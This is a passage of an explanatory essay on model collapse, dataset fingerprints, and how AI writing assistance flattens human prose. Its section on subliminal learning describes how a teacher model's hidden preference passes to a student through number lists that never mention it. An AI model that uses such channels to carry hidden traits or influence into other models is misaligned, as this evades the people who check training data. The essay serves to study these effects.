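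Whether a view survives depends more on the number of texts that contain it than on their percentage. In a sample of 10,000 texts, about 100 would contain the view, and the chance of losing all of them in one draw is negligible. A view is at serious risk of disappearing only when a sample would contain about one example or fewer. In a corpus of billions of documents, only views found on a handful of pages are that rare, probably including the case for lunar elections.

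Real models also make errors because they have limited capacity and training is imperfect. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it continue every passage, and trained the next model on the continuations. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The later models mostly wrote text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, plus some that it would never have produced.

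The test was harsh in two ways. The models generated their continuations with beam search, which looks for the most probable wording and so leaves unusual phrasing out of the next model's training data. The main version of the test also discarded all the human text after the first round. When the researchers kept a random 10% of it in every round, performance fell only slightly.

### Replacing human text or adding to it

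Old web pages stay online when a company releases a new model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when researchers added each round's AI text to the earlier data instead of replacing the earlier data with it. In the example above, a view that appeared in the first 100 texts could never disappear completely if those texts stayed in the pool. If the first 100 texts had missed the view, adding ten new human texts each round would give it about a 10% chance of entering the pool each time.

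Much of the dispute since then has been about what "collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, but another disagreed because it had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic failure in models trained on the web, but expect some rare content to disappear, at an unknown rate. They calculate that if models simply resampled their data, developers could train trillions of them before noticing the start of total collapse. Any particular rare view, however, can disappear in the first round.

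A result from November 2026 removes one unrealistic assumption. Earlier work on adding new human text had mostly assumed that developers could tell it from AI text. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, drop that assumption. In their simplified version, "training" means estimating the average and spread of a bell-shaped distribution from all the data so far. The estimates approach the true values if and only if this sum over all rounds grows without limit:

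sum of (human share of the new batch × new batch's share of all data)

Any fixed human share satisfies the condition, even 1%, and so does a share that shrinks slowly enough. But recovery is slower when AI supplies more than half of each batch. Below half, the error in the average shrinks about as fast as it would with human data alone. The set-up implies that with 90% AI text, halving the squared error takes about 32 times as much data instead of twice as much.

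AI text still makes up well below half of the web. However, a model can get the average right and still miss rare views, and language is far more complicated than a bell curve. Other recent papers are less optimistic. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) holds that even a small proportion of AI text can induce collapse, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulating data only delays it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) makes the more modest point that a model trained on accumulated data can still end up worse than one trained only on human data.

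Some harm may also appear before general ability declines. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) measured the gap between the sexes in how well models inferred people's occupations from their biographies. The gap stayed at roughly 11 to 13 points over repeated training on human text but reached 14 to 20 with AI text, generally before scores on academic questions fell much.

### What the loop does to different kinds of text

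In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained models on text that included earlier models' output, using posts from Twitter and Reddit and paragraphs from Wikipedia. In each of 20 generations, they fine-tuned a fresh small model on text from a growing pool, then added some of its output and some new human text to the pool. On one set of tweets, quality and variety almost stayed the same when AI wrote a sixteenth of the new text. They fell when it wrote an eighth, fell further at a quarter, and did not get much worse beyond a half. These shares can't be compared directly with the share of AI text on the web, because each model trained on only a few thousand short texts of one kind.

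The researchers then repeated the experiment on 800 groups of similar texts. Groups with a more varied vocabulary tended to deteriorate more. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that idiosyncratic writing may be more vulnerable. The outcome for each kind of site also depended mostly on the human text from that site, even when the models trained on several kinds. A forum where people paste chatbot replies back and forth could therefore change a lot while encyclopedia articles stayed much the same.

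The loop strengthened, weakened or reversed the models' initial political lean, depending on the lean of the human posts. A view that a chatbot favours will therefore not necessarily grow stronger with each generation.

### Dataset fingerprints

Models reliably pick up the style and subject matter of the corpus they are trained on. In *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a small classifier to recognise which open corpus a passage came from. C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb all consist of Common Crawl pages filtered by similar rules, yet the classifier identified the right one 75% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When choosing only between C4 and FineWeb, the classifier was right 88% of the time and two machine-learning researchers were right 63% of the time.

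Mansour and Heckel had three base models, each trained on a different corpus, generate text from a single starting token. A classifier trained only on the original corpora correctly identified the source corpus for 89.2% of this text. It scored 89.8% on passages from the corpora themselves, so the models reproduced nearly all the patterns it used to tell the corpora apart.

Some of these fingerprints are trivial, such as the extra blank lines in DCLM's text. To find out what else distinguishes the datasets, the researchers had GPT-4o mini rewrite passages from C4 and FineWeb and trained new classifiers on the rewrites. Accuracy fell from 87% to 80% after an ordinary rewrite, and to 66% when the instructions also discouraged formatting, compared with 50% for guessing. Layout therefore accounts for much of the fingerprint, but some differences in content and vocabulary remain after rewriting.

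One chatbot's style can pass to another in the same way. The small classifier could barely distinguish GPT-4o's answers to one set of prompts from DeepSeek-V3's, and Mansour and Heckel suspect that DeepSeek had trained on GPT-4o's answers. To test the idea, they trained a Qwen model on 30,000 of GPT-4o's answers. A stronger classifier could tell the Qwen model from GPT-4o 97% of the time before this training and 80% of the time afterward.

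A fingerprint describes a whole corpus, so this method could not show whether the corpus contained a few thousand manifestos. It does suggest that a filter keeps affecting training data after developers stop using it. If a developer selects polished explanatory prose, the model writes in that style, and its users then publish more of it for the next crawl to collect.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

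In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also pick up a trait from text that never mentions it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer containing anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats much more often than before.

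Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student having the same starting parameters. A small change to those parameters gives the teacher its preference for cats. Training the student to imitate the teacher, even on numbers, moves the student's parameters in roughly the same direction, so it acquires the preference too. A model with different starting parameters should not acquire the preference this way.

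Later experiments found that the effect can cross between unrelated models, but usually only weakly. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many pairs of small models on number lists. They counted a run as successful if the student gave the animal's name a higher probability than any comparison student did:

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in successful runs (points) |
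|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar gap with larger models. After training on a million number lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, another copy of Qwen named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama model trained on the same lists did so in a few per cent.

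The effect can also be fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student model named wolves 50% of the time when its prompt began with the same instructions as in training, but only 13% of the time without them. They found no effect when they adjusted all of a model's parameters instead of a small add-on, although Tang and colleagues did find one.

Subliminal learning is an unlikely way for the spiral persona to spread to new models. A new model trained from scratch would not share GPT-4o's starting parameters, and GPT-4o's text would be a small part of its data. The manifestos also describe the persona openly, so a model could learn about it from what they say. Subliminal learning matters more if a company fine-tunes a model on text from a closely related model. In that case, deleting every mention of spirals might leave some of the influence behind. Hidden preferences also seem to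 pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers.

No known study has tested the simpler question of whether models learn the persona's themes from earlier models' text that states them openly. Researchers could train otherwise identical models on crawls from before and after the spring of 2025 and compare how often the themes appear in long conversations.

### Whether AI help makes writers more alike

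People can also reject or edit what a chatbot writes before later models learn from it, but they seem to do so less than one might hope. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions. A chatbot then wrote a version from each person's rating, notes or full paragraph, which the person could edit until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed only 23% of the AI versions, mostly slightly, and preferred the AI versions to their own paragraphs 63% of the time.

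About 10,000 readers rated both versions without knowing which was which. The AI-assisted versions made the writers seem more confident, better educated, more optimistic and somewhat more extreme. They also made the writers seem more alike on 22 of 29 measures, partly because the chatbot changed weak writing more than strong writing. The changes were about half as large when the chatbot rewrote a full paragraph as when it worked from a rating alone. In a follow-up, warning writers about these effects did not make them edit more.

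In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found that models also push different essays in the same direction. They used 86 student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars, with comments from an expert and the students' own revisions. The students' changes were small and varied. Models from three companies made larger changes that moved the essays towards a shared region of meaning that none of the human essays occupied. This happened even when the instructions asked only for grammar corrections.

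The two studies' findings seem to conflict on how AI affects the opinions writers express. In a separate experiment with 100 people, Abdulhai and colleagues found nearly 70% more neutral essays among those who relied heavily on a chatbot, whereas Röttger and colleagues found that AI made writers seem more extreme. The tasks probably explain the difference. Röttger's chatbots had to express a position the writer had already given them, while Abdulhai's participants could let the chatbot decide what to argue. The pilot had a full draft and a firm view, so his case is closer to Röttger's, and AI would be more likely to make him sound sure of himself than to change his position on lunar elections.

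Other research also suggests that AI reduces stylistic variety. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an analysis of 880,000 texts in which AI made the writing more uniform and less complex but left the core content intact. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites evidence that AI help can steer users towards views the model tends to express and replace culturally distinct expression with styles the model handles better. But Dolezal and colleagues, using a cruder measure, found no significant loss of stylistic variety on new websites.

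### Fewer odd voices, more fringe text

As models learn from earlier models' text, fringe writing that is idiosyncratic and unaided could become rarer, because people let chatbots tidy it up and filters reject much of what remains. Fringe arguments in a shared AI style could become more common, because the same tidying helps them pass the filters.

Quality filtering alone could greatly increase the share of AI-written text in training data. Suppose that people publish 10,000 manifestos on the web, half of them written without AI and half rewritten by AI, and that GPT-3's quality classifier gives the unaided ones a score of 0.1 and the rewritten ones 0.5. GPT-3's selection rule would keep about 15 of the unaided manifestos and 130 of the rewritten ones. The rewritten ones would then make up about nine tenths of the manifestos in the training data, up from half on the web. These scores are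 invented, but the higher score for rewritten manifestos fits the finding that rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia raises their quality scores.

A later model trained on that mixture would learn to associate proposals to reorganise society around the moon with calm paragraphs and a closing summary. It might then use that style when helping the next person with such an idea. The idea would have a good chance of surviving, as planted claims usually did when Graf and colleagues had a model paraphrase documents. Details such as "Moonclock" and the father who drowned owing nothing would be more likely to disappear.

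Using many different models might slow this down, as the main finding of *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) suggests. The spiral manifestos are an extreme example of low model diversity, since nearly all began with one company's chatbot. But Abdulhai's three models came from three companies and still moved the essays in a common direction, so using models from different companies may not make prose much more varied.

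### Cut-off dates and human archives

Shumailov and colleagues want developers to keep access to web crawls made before chatbots became widely used. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the leading companies have already collected such data, and Common Crawl's older snapshots are public.

Filtering pages by a cut-off date is easy and needs no AI-text detector. The relevant date is when a crawler saved the page, because a copy saved in 2021 cannot contain ChatGPT's prose, even if its owner later edited the page. Publication dates are much less useful because most pages lack one.

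A strict cut-off at the end of 2022 would limit the AI prose in the training data but do very little about fringe views. It would exclude the spiral manifestos but keep every conspiracy theory and home-made physics theory from previous decades. The model would also learn nothing from later web pages, including those written without AI.

Developers could instead keep an archive of older human text and include a fixed share of it in each new corpus. Shumailov and colleagues' result with 10% of the original data supports this, although they tested the models on the same kind of old articles they had kept. The archive would need to hold raw crawls, because filtered corpora have already lost much of the unusual writing.

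An archive of old text cannot supply new human writing. The pilot's first draft was never online, so no crawler copied it, and the only surviving copy may be in the chatbot company's record of his conversation. Shumailov and colleagues expect records of how people interact with chatbots to become more valuable as AI text spreads. Training on these records would raise privacy problems, but they may contain much of the unpolished writing that people no longer publish.
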